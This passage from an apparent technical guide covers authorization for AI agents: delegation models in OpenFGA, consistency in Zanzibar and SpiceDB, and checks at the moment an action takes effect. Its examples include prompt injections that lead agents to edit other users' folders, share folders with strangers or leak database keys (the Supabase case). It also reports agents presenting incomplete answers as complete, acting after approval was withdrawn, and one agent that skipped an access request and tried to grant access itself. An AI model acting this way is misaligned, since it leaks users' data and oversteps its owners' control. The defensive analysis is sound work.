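In the last column of the table, Alice gets her refund, but the support agent can't read the note, so it can't tell her that the refund was approved. The author acknowledges that most real systems need delegated tasks to return some data, and suggests classifying data when an agent writes it, producing redacted summaries, and filtering replies before they leave the system.

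Classification could work well here. The ops agent could store its decision separately from Alice's details, and the company could give the first task access to the decision alone:

```
task:TASK-001   reader   decision:TASK-002
```

If ordinary code accepts only "approved" or "refused" as the decision, a misled ops agent can't put Alice's address there.

A redacted summary is riskier if a model writes it, because the model may leave in something it should have removed. The hidden instruction may also have reached the ops agent along with the delegated work. *FAVA* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a label such as "pii" (personally identifiable information) stays on everything derived from the labeled data unless a trusted sanitizer transforms it. Under this rule, Alice's summary would still be treated as sensitive unless the company trusted the component that wrote it.

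An output filter can recognise a social security number by its format. Format isn't enough to decide whether to block an address, because sending Alice's address to Alice may be fine, but sending it to a stranger is a leak. The filter also needs the recipient's identity and their relationship to the account.

Denying a read can also make an agent's answer misleading. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests this with 72 invented business tasks, most of which have relevant evidence that the agent can't access. In one, the agent must recommend whether a company should go through with a deal. The documents it can see support going ahead cautiously, but a restricted document reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. One visible document mentions that restricted material is missing. An agent that ignores this can recommend the deal without breaking any access rule.

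In preliminary tests on this kind of task, Claude Haiku presented an incomplete answer as complete in 29% of the cases with missing evidence. GPT-4o did so in 5%, and three other models never did. On a set of compliance audits, none of the five made this mistake. Each set had only about 20 cases with missing evidence, and the models didn't all run under the same conditions, so the differences between them are uncertain.

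Tallam recommends that agents report what is missing and which conclusions it affects. If the results store returned an explicit denial instead of an empty result, the support agent could tell Alice that a review exists and that someone else has to give her the outcome.

### Answers built from several permitted sources

So far, each check has covered one read or one action. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also by Tallam, describes a harder problem called aggregation inference. An agent may have permission to read each of several sources, but combining them can reveal something that none of them shows alone. If an agent uses a function *f* to combine sources *d*₁ to *d*ₙ into a result

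*r* = *f*(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

then permission to read every source doesn't settle whether the requester should see *r*.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three sets of records. One links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and the third contains insurance claims. Together they show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. Someone could infer that he is worried about his heart.

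One possible rule is to release a result only to a person *u* who may read all of its sources:

Check(*u*, viewer, *d*) for every *d* in Sources(*r*)

This would stop the reply to the stranger even if the support agent had read the note, because the reply draws on Alice's record. It wouldn't protect John from an employee who may view all three sets of records. The system also needs a complete list of sources, which is hard to compile when agents find new ones as they work.

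*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* treats the general problem as unsolved. ReBAC has no built-in way to group a set of reads and limit how an agent combines them. Tallam suggests recording which sources contributed to a result, tracking how data moves between steps, and forbidding particular combinations, though a company can only forbid the combinations it has thought of.

Models can try to judge combinations that nobody has listed. Patil and colleagues tested this in 119 invented scenarios, with an attacker that questioned several agents in turn. When the agents reasoned about each question separately, they prevented the sensitive inference in 31% of cases with Qwen3-32B, 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% with GPT-5. When they shared their histories and any of them could veto an answer, the rates rose to 87–90%.

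With the veto, harmless combinations succeeded in only 66% to 70% of cases, about as often as without it. In the best version, the agents blocked the sensitive inference and allowed the matching harmless one in 62% of pairs. The attacker started with a correct plan for combining the answers, so these tests may overstate how easily a real attacker would succeed.

Tracking where data came from gives a firmer rule. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and tool results could have influenced an action, including across agents. One of its rules is:

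```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks an action that sends something to an outsider if the action depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. The reply to the stranger depends on his ticket and on Alice's record, so the rule would block it.

It would also block harmless replies. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context, so once the support agent had read the note, it couldn't tell Alice that her refund was approved. Storing the decision separately wouldn't help unless the policy made an exception, because the decision also depends on her record.

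Palumbo and colleagues measured this tradeoff on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection. A FORGE policy based on these dependencies reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but agents completed 62.5% of tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 83.7%.

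## A delegation model for agents built on OpenFGA

The refund demonstration uses six manually written tuples for two agents. A company with hundreds of agents needs general rules for how people pass authority to agents and how agents pass it on. Amjad Ibrahim and Yong Li of Huawei propose such rules in *Overlaying Governance*, for companies to add to the relationship policies they already use for their staff. They prove that an agent can reach a resource only through a person who already has access to it. The proof doesn't establish that this is the person the agent is currently working for, which matters when several people share an agent.

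### Delegation and scope

The model adds three types to a company's existing users and resources. An agent is a subject with its own identity. A session is one running instance of an agent. A scope is an area of work, such as a project or a department, and can contain smaller scopes.

People delegate to agents, and agents can delegate to other agents, which produces a delegation chain. An agent may use a permission on a resource only if it meets two conditions:

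- The agent has an active session in the resource's scope, or in a larger scope that contains it.
- A delegation chain leads to the agent from a person who has that permission.

The rules for people stay as they were. Ibrahim and Li give the definitions for viewing a folder and say that other permissions follow the same pattern. For editing, and leaving out nested folders, the main definitions in OpenFGA's notation are:

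```
model
  schema 1.1

type user
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent, agent with not_expired]
    define can_execute_on_my_behalf: delegatee or can_execute_on_my_behalf from delegatee

type agent
  relations
    define delegatee: [agent, agent with not_expired]
    define can_execute_on_my_behalf: delegatee or can_execute_on_my_behalf from delegatee

type session
  relations
    define actor: [agent]

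type scope
  relations
    define parent: [scope]
    define holder: [session]
    define agents: actor from holder or agents from parent

type folder
  relations
    define in_scope: [scope]
    define editor: [user]
    define agents_in_scope: agents from in_scope
    define agents_of_editors: can_execute_on_my_behalf from editor
    define delegated_agent_editor: agents_in_scope and agents_of_editors
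    define can_edit: editor or delegated_agent_editor

condition not_expired(expires_at: timestamp, current_time: timestamp) {
  current_time < expires_at
}
```

The relation can_execute_on_my_behalf includes the agents a person delegated to, the agents those agents delegated to, and so on down the chain. The "and" in delegated_agent_editor means that both conditions must hold.

### Bob and agent1

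In Ibrahim and Li's example, a user called Bob delegates to agent1 for one hour. They give him permission to view a folder. Here he may edit it, to match the definitions above:

```
agent:agent1     delegatee   user:bob         (expires after one hour)
agent:agent1     actor       session:s1
session:s1       holder      scope:org-eng
scope:org-eng    in_scope    folder:folder1
user:bob         editor      folder:folder1
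```

When agent1 tries to edit the folder, the enforcement point sends this query to the engine:

Check(agent:agent1, can_edit, folder:folder1)

1. No tuple makes agent1 an editor, so the engine evaluates delegated_agent_editor.
2. The folder is in the scope org-eng, which has the session s1, and agent1 is the actor in s1. The first condition holds.
3. Bob is an editor of the folder and has delegated to agent1, and the hour isn't over. The second condition also holds.
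4. The engine returns yes.

The delegation tuple expires after an hour, and access is then denied. Removing the session from the scope has the same effect. To pass some of the work to agent2, agent1 would have to delegate to it, and agent2 would also need a session in the scope.

The choice of scope greatly affects the blast radius. If s1 were in a scope for the whole organisation, agent1 could edit every folder in the organisation that Bob can edit.

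### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, some of which a company can combine:

| Type | Limit on the agent | How a company could set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None: the agent can do whatever the person can | A plain delegation tuple |
| Scoped | Only some of the person's actions or resources | Scopes limit the resources, and the company must add any limits on actions |
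| Conditional | Only in certain circumstances, such as on the office network | A condition on the delegation tuple |
| Temporal | Only until or after a certain time | A condition on the delegation tuple |
| Depth-bounded | At most *K* onward delegations, so *K* = 0 forbids any | A separate relation for each permitted level |
| Group | Only if several people approve | Trusted code confirms the approvals before it writes the tuple |

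Full delegation amounts to impersonation. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) warns that anyone who compromises such an agent can do everything the user's token allows. Red Hat recommends giving the agent only the permissions that both the user and the agent have.

The published definitions are weak at limiting an agent's actions. A delegation tuple records that agent1 may act for Bob, but not what it may do for him. If Bob can edit a folder, agent1 can edit it too, even if he only wanted a summary.

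This affects one of Ibrahim and Li's examples. Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates document reading to DocReader and code repository changes to Copilot. A design document contains a malicious instruction to push the repository's contents to production. Ibrahim and Li say DocReader couldn't follow the instruction because its delegation covers only reading.

The published definitions have no separate delegation for reading. If Alice may write to the repository, and the repository is in the same scope as the document, DocReader meets both conditions for writing to the repository. For the write to be refused, as in the example, the company would have to put the repository in a scope where DocReader has no session, or add a condition on the action. Ibrahim and Li leave policy designers to define which permissions are narrower than others, and list a formal treatment as future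 work.

### The soundness theorem

Ibrahim and Li's main theorem states that whenever an agent has a permission on a resource, some person has the same permission, a valid delegation chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope. For an agent *a*, a permission *p* and an object *o*:

Check(*a*, *p*, *o*) ⟹ there is a person *u* with Check(*u*, *p*, *o*), *u* ⇝⁺ *a* and Scoped(*a*, *o*)

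Here *u* ⇝⁺ *a* stands for a chain of one or more valid delegation tuples from *u* to *a*.

The proof has two cases, because an agent could have the permission through either the company's original rules or the new rule. Agents are a new type, so the original rules grant them no permissions. The permission must therefore come from the new rule, which requires both conditions. The scope condition directly gives Scoped(*a*, *o*).

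The condition on delegation gives a chain from someone who has the permission on *o* or on a folder above it. If the permission is on *o*, that person is *u*. If it is on a higher folder, the proof goes down from that folder one level at a time. People's permissions pass down through the same folders, so that person also has the permission on *o*.

A companion result shows that adding the model never changes what people can access. The theorem needs six conditions:

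- The company's policy doesn't already use the names of the new types and relations.
- Every delegation chain starts from a person.
- The person at the start of the chain already has the permission.
- No agent is already a subject in the company's original policy.
- The definitions don't refer to each other in a circle that the engine can't evaluate.
- If agents inherit a permission from a parent folder, people inherit it in the same way.

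A developer could easily break the third condition. The delegation rule in Ibrahim and Li's appendix for implementers starts chains from viewers, owners and editors. If a developer copied this rule literally for editing, a viewer's agent could edit a folder that the viewer can only read. The definition of agents_of_editors above avoids this by starting chains only from editors.

A company may have already broken the fourth condition by giving an agent its own access. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* shows how to make an agent a member of a project, just like an employee, so that it can read the project and its issues without any person having delegated to it. OpenFGA recommends this for lasting permissions, but the theorem doesn't cover agents with this kind of access.

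Groups also complicate the translation into OpenFGA. In Ibrahim and Li's coding example, the viewers of a folder can include groups, and delegation starts from every viewer. OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* does not allow groups or derived relations after the word "from", so a developer can't write "can_execute_on_my_behalf from viewer" in that policy. The developer needs extra relations from the folder to the group and from the group to each member, and must make sure that these relations don't let in anyone who lacks the permission.

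### An agent that works for both Ana and Ben

Ibrahim and Li built their model around the question of why an agent may perform an action on a resource on behalf of a particular user. But the query they send to the engine contains only the agent, the permission and the resource, not the user.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are colleagues who use the same assistant. Each has delegated to it, and each has a session open in a scope of their own:

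```
agent:assistant   delegatee   user:ana
agent:assistant   delegatee   user:ben
agent:assistant   actor       session:s1
agent:assistant   actor       session:s2
session:s1        holder      scope:ana-work
session:s2        holder      scope:ben-work
scope:ana-work    in_scope    folder:ana
scope:ben-work    in_scope    folder:ben
user:ana          editor      folder:ana
user:ben          editor      folder:ben
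```

In session s1, Ana asks the assistant to summarise a document. Planted text in the document tells it to edit a file in Ben's folder, and the model proposes the call. The enforcement point sends this query:

Check(agent:assistant, can_edit, folder:ben)

The assistant has a session in Ben's scope because s2 is open. Ben can edit the folder and has delegated to the assistant, so both conditions hold and the engine returns yes. The assistant then changes Ben's file while working on a task for Ana. The theorem still holds, with Ben as the person *u*. This is a confused deputy in the narrow sense, even though the check worked as designed.

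Ibrahim and Li describe a session as an agent acting under a specific delegation, but none of their definitions, including those in the appendix, connects a session to the user who started it. They also say that checks identify the acting party through the session's actor. Both sessions here have the same actor, so this doesn't distinguish Ana's task from Ben's. A company could add a condition that Ben's delegation counts only when Ben is the requester, but the theorem doesn't require one.

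With a shared scope, the assistant can edit Ben's folders during Ana's task even if Ben has no open session. Suppose 300 employees at a company have delegated to one assistant, and each can edit 40 folders that nobody else can. If all the folders are in one scope, a single session lets the assistant edit 12,000 folders during Ana's task, although Ana herself can edit only 40. If everyone has a separate scope and 25 people have sessions open, the assistant can edit 1,000.

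A similar problem arises when someone withdraws a delegation. Ibrahim and Li show that an agent loses access once no person meets all the theorem's requirements, provided that the check uses current tuples. But if Ana and Ben can both edit a budget folder and have both delegated to the assistant, it can still edit the folder through Ben after Ana withdraws her delegation.

### A separate agent identity for each requester

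One repair is to give Ana and Ben different agents (agent:assistant-ana and agent:assistant-ben). Both agents can run the same software and model. Ana delegates only to hers, and trusted code selects it when she logs in. The attack on Ben's folder then fails because Ben has never delegated to Ana's agent. The theorem also becomes much more useful, because the person *u* has to be Ana if only her delegations lead to the agent.

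WorkOS, which sells login and access software, has a product that works this way. A company defines an agent once, with a maximum set of permissions, and the product creates an instance for each user the agent works for. Each instance gets only the permissions in that set that its user also holds.

This repair fails if the separate agents share a helper. If Ana's agent and Ben's agent both delegate to agent:docs, it is in both people's delegation chains. It can then edit Ben's folder while working for Ana, if it has a session in his scope. The company therefore needs a separate identity for every agent in each employee's chain, which comes to 1,500 identities for 300 employees with five agents per chain.

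### An additional check on the requester

The other repair keeps the shared assistant and adds the requester to the decision. For a requester *r*, an agent *a* and a folder *o*, the enforcement point requires:

Check(*r*, can_edit, *o*) and Check(*a*, can_execute_on_my_behalf, *r*) and Check(*a*, agents_in_scope, *o*)

These are the theorem's three requirements with the requester in place of "some person". The first check is enough to stop the attack on Ben's folder, because Ana can't edit it. The second extends the shop's delegate condition to chains. It matters for folders that both Ana and Ben can edit, where Ben's delegation would otherwise let the assistant act for Ana.

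This rule also works for a shared helper, because it checks only for a chain from Ana to the agent, regardless of the chain from Ben. But trusted code has to pass her identity along at every handover, as in the refund example.

Other proposals also include both the user's and the agent's identities. Auth0 says an agent acting for one user shouldn't be able to satisfy a task that another user created. Cerbos' *Delegated authorization* describes a draft standard for tool calls that makes the logged-in person the subject of the query and also requires an autonomous agent's identity. Cerbos sells authorization software and contributes to the group that drafted the standard.

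Checking the requester is probably safer for agents that share helpers, because a new helper doesn't need a new identity for every user. Separate identities suit a simple assistant that works alone, and they make logs easier to read.

### Choosing the right session

Even with the check on the requester, the assistant can combine sessions. Suppose the budget folder is in Ben's scope and Ana can edit it too. She limited her own session to ana-work, so the assistant shouldn't touch the budget during this task. But all three checks pass, because Ben's session puts the budget in the assistant's scope, Ana has permission to edit it, and she has delegated to the assistant.

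OpenFGA describes a similar problem in which a person belongs to several organisations. Anne is a project manager at organisations A, B and C. Project X belongs to A, which shares it with B. Anne should be able to view and delete the project while logged in to A, only view it while logged in to B, and do neither while logged in to C. If the application stored her current organisation as a tuple, two browser windows logged in to different organisations would interfere with each other.

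To avoid this, the application sends her current organisation as a contextual tuple, which exists for only one check. A company could do the same with agent sessions. The enforcement point would send the tuple that links s1 to ana-work and leave out the one for s2. This works only if the company doesn't also store the session tuples, because contextual tuples add to the stored ones and don't hide them.

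The table shows what happens during Ana's task in s1 when both sessions are open. In the column for separate agents, Ana's agent has only one session.

| Call during Ana's task | Published rule | Separate agents | Check on requester | Check on requester, with current session only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's folder, at her request | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ben's folder | Runs | Refused | Refused | Refused |
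| Budget folder in Ben's scope | Runs | Refused | Runs | Refused |
| Ana's folder, because of planted text | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Separate agents have the same weakness if Ana opens two sessions. A task in one session could use the other's scope, so the company would need to send the current session in that design too.

No version of the rule stops the same-account harm in the last row. Narrower scopes can reduce the number of folders at risk. Intent-based access control goes further by deriving an agent's permissions from what the user asked it to do.

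### The cost of the checks

Ibrahim and Li's experiments measured only speed and memory use. Before the speed tests, they checked a small set of access decisions by hand. They ran no injection attacks, so their argument that an injection can't expand an agent's access relies on the proof and the coding example.

The evaluation used artificial data for two kinds of system, one like Google Drive, with documents in nested folders, and one like Slack, with channels in workspaces. The largest Drive graph had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples. For each graph, the evaluation compared the original policy with the same policy plus the delegation model. Each run performed 1,000 operations on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory.

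The runs with the delegation model also included writes, which made up a fifth of the operations. Each write added three tuples, to delegate to an agent, start a session and place it in a scope. These are the results for the smallest and largest graphs:

| Graph | Tuples with the model | Median check without the model | Median check with the model | Mean check time, relative to baseline | Median write |
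|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive | 150 | 2.0 ms | 2.2 ms | 1.10 times | 5.2 ms |
| Largest Drive | 786,300 | 5.3 ms | 6.8 ms | 2.20 times | 9.4 ms |
| Smallest Slack | 120 | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.01 times | 4.5 ms |
| Largest Slack | 386,700 | 3.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 2.16 times | 5.2 ms |

The median check time stayed under 7 ms in every test, and memory use rose by at most 20%. In the largest Drive graph, however, the median rose by about 30% while the mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. Ibrahim and Li don't report how slow the worst ones were. An agent that makes many calls will sometimes have to wait for one of these slow checks.

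The comparison doesn't isolate how much the new rules slow down checks, because the baseline runs had no writes. Some of the difference may come from writes slowing down the checks around them. The data was also simpler than a real company's might be. Delegation chains had at most three links, and each agent had one or two sessions.

For a single tool call, the delay is small compared with the time a model takes to reply. The repair with three checks would take about 20 ms if they ran one after another at 7 ms each. OpenFGA suggests sending the checks on the user and the agent together as a batch, which may reduce this. Search is harder, because checking 1,000 documents one at a time at 7 ms each would add seven seconds.

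## Relationships that are out of date or changed by the agent

A relationship check can only be as accurate as the tuples it reads. If Ana removes Ben from a folder but the engine still uses older data, the check will let Ben's agent in. An agent can also add a wrong tuple itself, for example by sharing a folder that its requester meant to keep private.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Out-of-date answers are a side effect of making checks fast. Google's Zanzibar, the model for OpenFGA, manages permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the system stored more than two trillion relationship tuples in nearly 100 terabytes. It answered about four million checks per second at peak, 95% of them within roughly 10 milliseconds.

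To achieve this, Zanzibar keeps copies of the tuples in more than 30 locations and usually answers from a nearby copy, which may be several seconds behind. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem and describe two forms of it:

- Alice removes Bob from a folder, and a colleague then moves documents into it. If a check ignores the order of these changes, Bob may see the documents.
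- Alice removes Bob from a document, and a colleague then adds new text. If a check uses permissions from before the removal, Bob can read the new text.

Zanzibar prevents the first by timestamping every change and running each check on a snapshot of all the tuples as they stood at one moment. Any snapshot that includes the move also includes the earlier removal.

To prevent the second, it uses consistency tokens, which Google calls zookies:

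1. When someone saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether they may. Zanzibar checks the latest tuples and, if the answer is yes, returns a token that encodes the time of the check.
2. The application stores the token with the content.
3. When someone later opens the content, the application sends the token with the check. Zanzibar must then use a snapshot at least as recent as the token.

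If Alice removed Bob at time *T*₁, the token for the new text has time *T*₂, and the later check uses a snapshot from time *T*, then:

*T* ≥ *T*₂ > *T*₁

The snapshot therefore includes the removal, and Bob can't read the new text.

### Ben loses access while his agent is working

Suppose that Ana owns a folder with two documents, "salaries" and "plan". Ben is an editor of the folder, which lets him read, change and delete both. An agent is working for him:

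| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | Ana saves "plan" for the last time |
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads "salaries" for Ben, and the engine caches the data it used for the check |
| 10:00:02 | Ana removes Ben from the folder |
| 10:00:03 | Ana adds next year's pay to "salaries" |
| 10:00:04 | The agent tries to read "salaries" again and delete "plan" |

Both of the agent's last two calls are now cross-account actions. The result depends on how recent the engine's data has to be:

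| Data used for the check | Read "salaries" | Delete "plan" |
|---|---|---|
| Cached data from 10:00:00 | Runs | Runs |
| At least as recent as the document's last save | Refused | May run |
| At least as recent as Ben's removal | Refused | Refused |
| The latest data at 10:00:04 | Refused | Refused |

In the second row, the token stored with "salaries" is from 10:00:03, after the removal. The token for "plan" is from 09:30, so the cached data from 10:00:00 is recent enough, and the agent can delete the document. A token from the last save protects new content from people who have lost access, but it doesn't stop them from changing or deleting old content. Zanzibar therefore ignores tokens and checks the latest snapshot when someone wants to change content.

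The tuple that makes the agent Ben's delegate can be out of date in the same way. If Ben withdraws the delegation, an engine that uses cached data may let the agent keep acting as his delegate for a few seconds.

### Consistency settings in SpiceDB and OpenFGA

SpiceDB is an open-source engine inspired by Zanzibar. Each check can use one of four settings, according to *Consistency*, part of the documentation from AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB. The default, minimize_latency, uses recent data likely to be in the cache. With at_least_as_fresh, the application supplies a ZedToken, SpiceDB's version of a zookie. The fully_consistent setting reads the latest data, and at_exact_snapshot reads data from one particular moment.

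With the default setting, a check can miss changes made in about the last five seconds, according to AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency*. That would be long enough for Ben's agent to delete "plan". To explain why callers need a choice of settings, AuthZed also gives the example of a deletion by someone who has just lost access.

The third row of the table follows from AuthZed's advice that applications store a new ZedToken when access changes as well as when content changes. Ben's access comes from the folder, so the application has to use the folder's token when it checks a document inside it.

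OpenFGA has only two consistency modes and does not yet support consistency tokens. According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, the default MINIMIZE_LATENCY uses the cache when possible, and HIGHER_CONSISTENCY goes directly to the database. Caching is off by default, so the modes make no difference until an operator turns it on.

Auth0 FGA, a hosted service with the same two settings, does use caches. Its two cache layers each keep data for 10 seconds, so a check may still use a tuple up to 20 seconds after it is deleted. HIGHER_CONSISTENCY skips both caches, but a change made in one region may still take time to reach another.

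Permission checks that require recent data can take longer. In Zanzibar, the median check took about 3 milliseconds whether or not the application sent a very recent token. But when the token was less than 10 seconds old, the slowest 5% of checks took at least 60 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for older tokens, because Zanzibar often had to contact another region. AuthZed and OpenFGA both warn against requesting the latest data for every check.

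OpenFGA suggests doing so only for resources that have changed recently, although the sample code on the same page reverses the two cases. For agents, choosing by type of call makes more sense. An extra 60 milliseconds hardly matters before a deletion, while a search that checks hundreds of documents can use cached data with tokens.

### The gap between the check and the effect

Even a fully consistent check in SpiceDB uses a snapshot from the start of the call, so it misses later changes. The gap between the snapshot and the action is much longer if an agent gets permission at the start of a task and acts on it minutes later.

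In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release. The owner withdraws approval before the agent publishes it. The software hasn't changed, so a check that compares versions passes, and the agent publishes the release without permission.

He proposes repeating the authorization at the moment of the change. The service must find one complete justification that meets five conditions:

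- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on, such as the version of a document, haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are finished.
- The action is exactly the one approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow that is making the request.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and approval 4 covers version 8. The ticket is now at version 8, and the owner has withdrawn approval 4. A service that checks each condition separately could accept approval 3 as still in force and approval 4 as matching the current version, and then allow a change that no valid approval covers.

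Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, checks for a complete justification before the call reaches the service. The service then checks again in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, so nobody can withdraw approval between the second check and the change.

Stopping an agent as soon as the owner withdraws approval is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the data. The approval service issues a reservation, a single-use permit for one exact action, with an expiry time. If the owner withdraws approval after the reservation is issued, the agent can still use it until it expires.

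### How agents responded to withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models would notice such changes themselves. The agents' instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model did 36 runs with no signal of a change, 36 with a notice and 36 with a tool for querying the status. In every run, he withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions partway through. These are the runs in which the agent made the change anyway, with no protection in the service:

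| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the others. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to read about the change. The last column is more informative. Sonnet 5.5 could have asked whether the approval still held, but it queried the status after the change in only 12 runs.

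When the service repeated the check, no unauthorized change went through. This follows from the design, since the service and the scoring applied the same rule, so comparing different kinds of check is more informative. When the approval and the data were in separate services, a second check just before the write caught approvals withdrawn earlier but missed those withdrawn between the check and the write. Reservations caught both, although in these runs the withdrawal always came before the approval service issued the reservation.

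The pause for human approval in LangChain creates a similar gap. The reviewer sees the data as it was when the model requested a change, and LangChain runs the call after approval without checking the data again. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during the pause, LangChain made 28 changes that the approval no longer covered. In matching runs, the code connecting CommitGate to LangChain refused all 28 before the tool ran.

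CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. Busy resources are a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 workers' approvals out of date.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 published security advisories for agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval remained valid after someone changed a script, a setting or something else it depended on. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is. The tests used invented tasks and his own policies.

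The main lesson for relationship checks is to run them on every tool call and after any human approval. This shortens the gap between the check and the action from minutes to milliseconds. Zanzibar doesn't close the remaining gap, because it doesn't require the application to check permission and save the content in a single transaction. That is probably acceptable for most edits to a shared folder, but a company may want a reservation for a large payment.

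The requester's instructions can also change during a task. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves flights for two passengers, then changes one passenger's travel date. The paper's system withdraws approval for that passenger's flight, keeps it for the other, and asks the user only about what is missing. A relationship tuple wouldn't change in this case, because the user is still allowed to book both flights.

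### When the agent writes the tuples

Sharing a file, adding someone to a group and inviting a colleague to a project all write tuples. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise a document, and planted text in it says to share her folder with a stranger. Ana owns the folder and the assistant is her delegate, so the check passes and the tool writes:

```
user:stranger   editor   folder:pay
```

The stranger can now log in and open the folder without the agent, and deleting the document that contained the planted text won't remove his access. He can also read whatever Ana adds to the folder later. If the text causes the agent to add him to a group that can edit 300 folders, that one tuple lets him edit all of them.

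Linking a new email address to an Instagram account poses the same danger, because a later password reset may rely on the new address. A check against the current tuples can't detect that a permitted change will cause later checks to return wrong answers.

Agents may also try to change permissions even when no attacker is involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes testing an enterprise assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, and without being told to, the agent skipped the request and tried to call the permission endpoint, which grants access.

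This is one practitioner's anecdote, and Vuppala doesn't name the model or say how often this happened or whether the call succeeded. But it shows why a filter for malicious text wouldn't be enough, since the conversation contained none.

### A policy that allows editing but not sharing

A company can let agents edit on an owner's behalf while reserving sharing for people. In OpenFGA's notation:

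```
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type user
  relations
    define delegate: [agent]

type folder
  relations
    define owner: [user]
    define editor: [user]
    define owners_agent: delegate from owner
    define can_edit: owner or editor or owners_agent
    define can_share: owner
```

An owner's agent can edit, but only an owner can share, and the policy doesn't accept an agent as an owner. For a requester *r*, an agent *a*, a permission *p* and a folder *o*, the enforcement point requires:

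Check(*r*, *p*, *o*) and Check(*a*, *p*, *o*) and Check(*a*, delegate, *r*)

| Call during Ana's task | Does Ana have the permission? | Does the assistant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the folder, at her request | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Share the folder, because of planted text | Yes | No | Refused |
| Share the folder, at her request | Yes | No | Refused |

The call must carry a token that names both Ana and the assistant, because sharing would succeed with a token that names only Ana. The assistant also shouldn't have a credential for writing tuples directly to the engine, because it could then grant access without going through the enforcement point.

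If documents inherit permissions from their folder, moving one from a private folder to a shared one shares it with everyone who has access to the shared folder. The application should therefore require can_share for any move that adds readers. An agent that can edit both folders could still copy the text from one to the other, so this policy restricts changes to the tuples but does not fully protect the contents.

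The last row of the table shows the work the policy prevents. Ana can't ask her assistant to give a new colleague access to a project, invite a contractor or arrange cover for her holiday. In a company where people share files all day, employees may find this annoying enough to ask for an exception.

Biometric Update illustrates a compromise with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who needs to see a dashboard. The agent prepares a request, Emily confirms it, and someone with authority over the dashboard approves it. A separate service then checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority before granting the access. It takes the details of the access from the approved record, not from the agent.

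For riskier requests, the person has to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey. Ana could approve sharing the same way. She would still have to read the recipient's name before tapping, but the agent could do everything else.

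## The Supabase and GitHub demonstrations: attacks within the requester's own rights

A relationship check can approve every step of an attack even when its tuples are correct and current, as two demonstrations from 2025 show. In each, a stranger's text led an agent to copy private data to a place where the stranger could read it. The person using the agent had the right both to read the data and to write to that place.

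### A support ticket that asks for a private table

Supabase provides databases for app developers and publishes a server that lets agents query them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A team at General Analysis showed how an outsider could use an agent connected to this server to get secrets out of a company's database. Willison (2025) quotes the central parts of the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

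The company in the scenario keeps customers' messages in a table named support_messages. According to a write-up from Tansive, an open-source project for running agents, another table, integration_tokens, contains secret keys. A developer works in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent connects to the database as service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the rules for which rows each user may see.

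The attacker files a support ticket in which he tells the agent to read integration_tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent reads and follows the instruction. The attacker then opens his own ticket and finds the keys.

Suppose that the company ran a relationship check at every step, and that the developer administers the database:

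| Step | Relationship check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker posts his message | Check(attacker, requester, ticket:9) | Yes |
| The agent reads the tickets | Check(developer, reader, support_messages) | Yes |
| The agent reads the keys | Check(developer, reader, integration_tokens) | Yes |
| The agent adds the keys to the ticket | Check(developer, writer, support_messages) | Yes |
| The attacker reads the ticket | Check(attacker, requester, ticket:9) | Yes |

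The delegate condition also holds, because the developer chose to use the agent. The attacker has no right to the keys, but the agent copies them into a ticket he is allowed to read, so he never requests them from the database.

### What a narrower database account would have stopped
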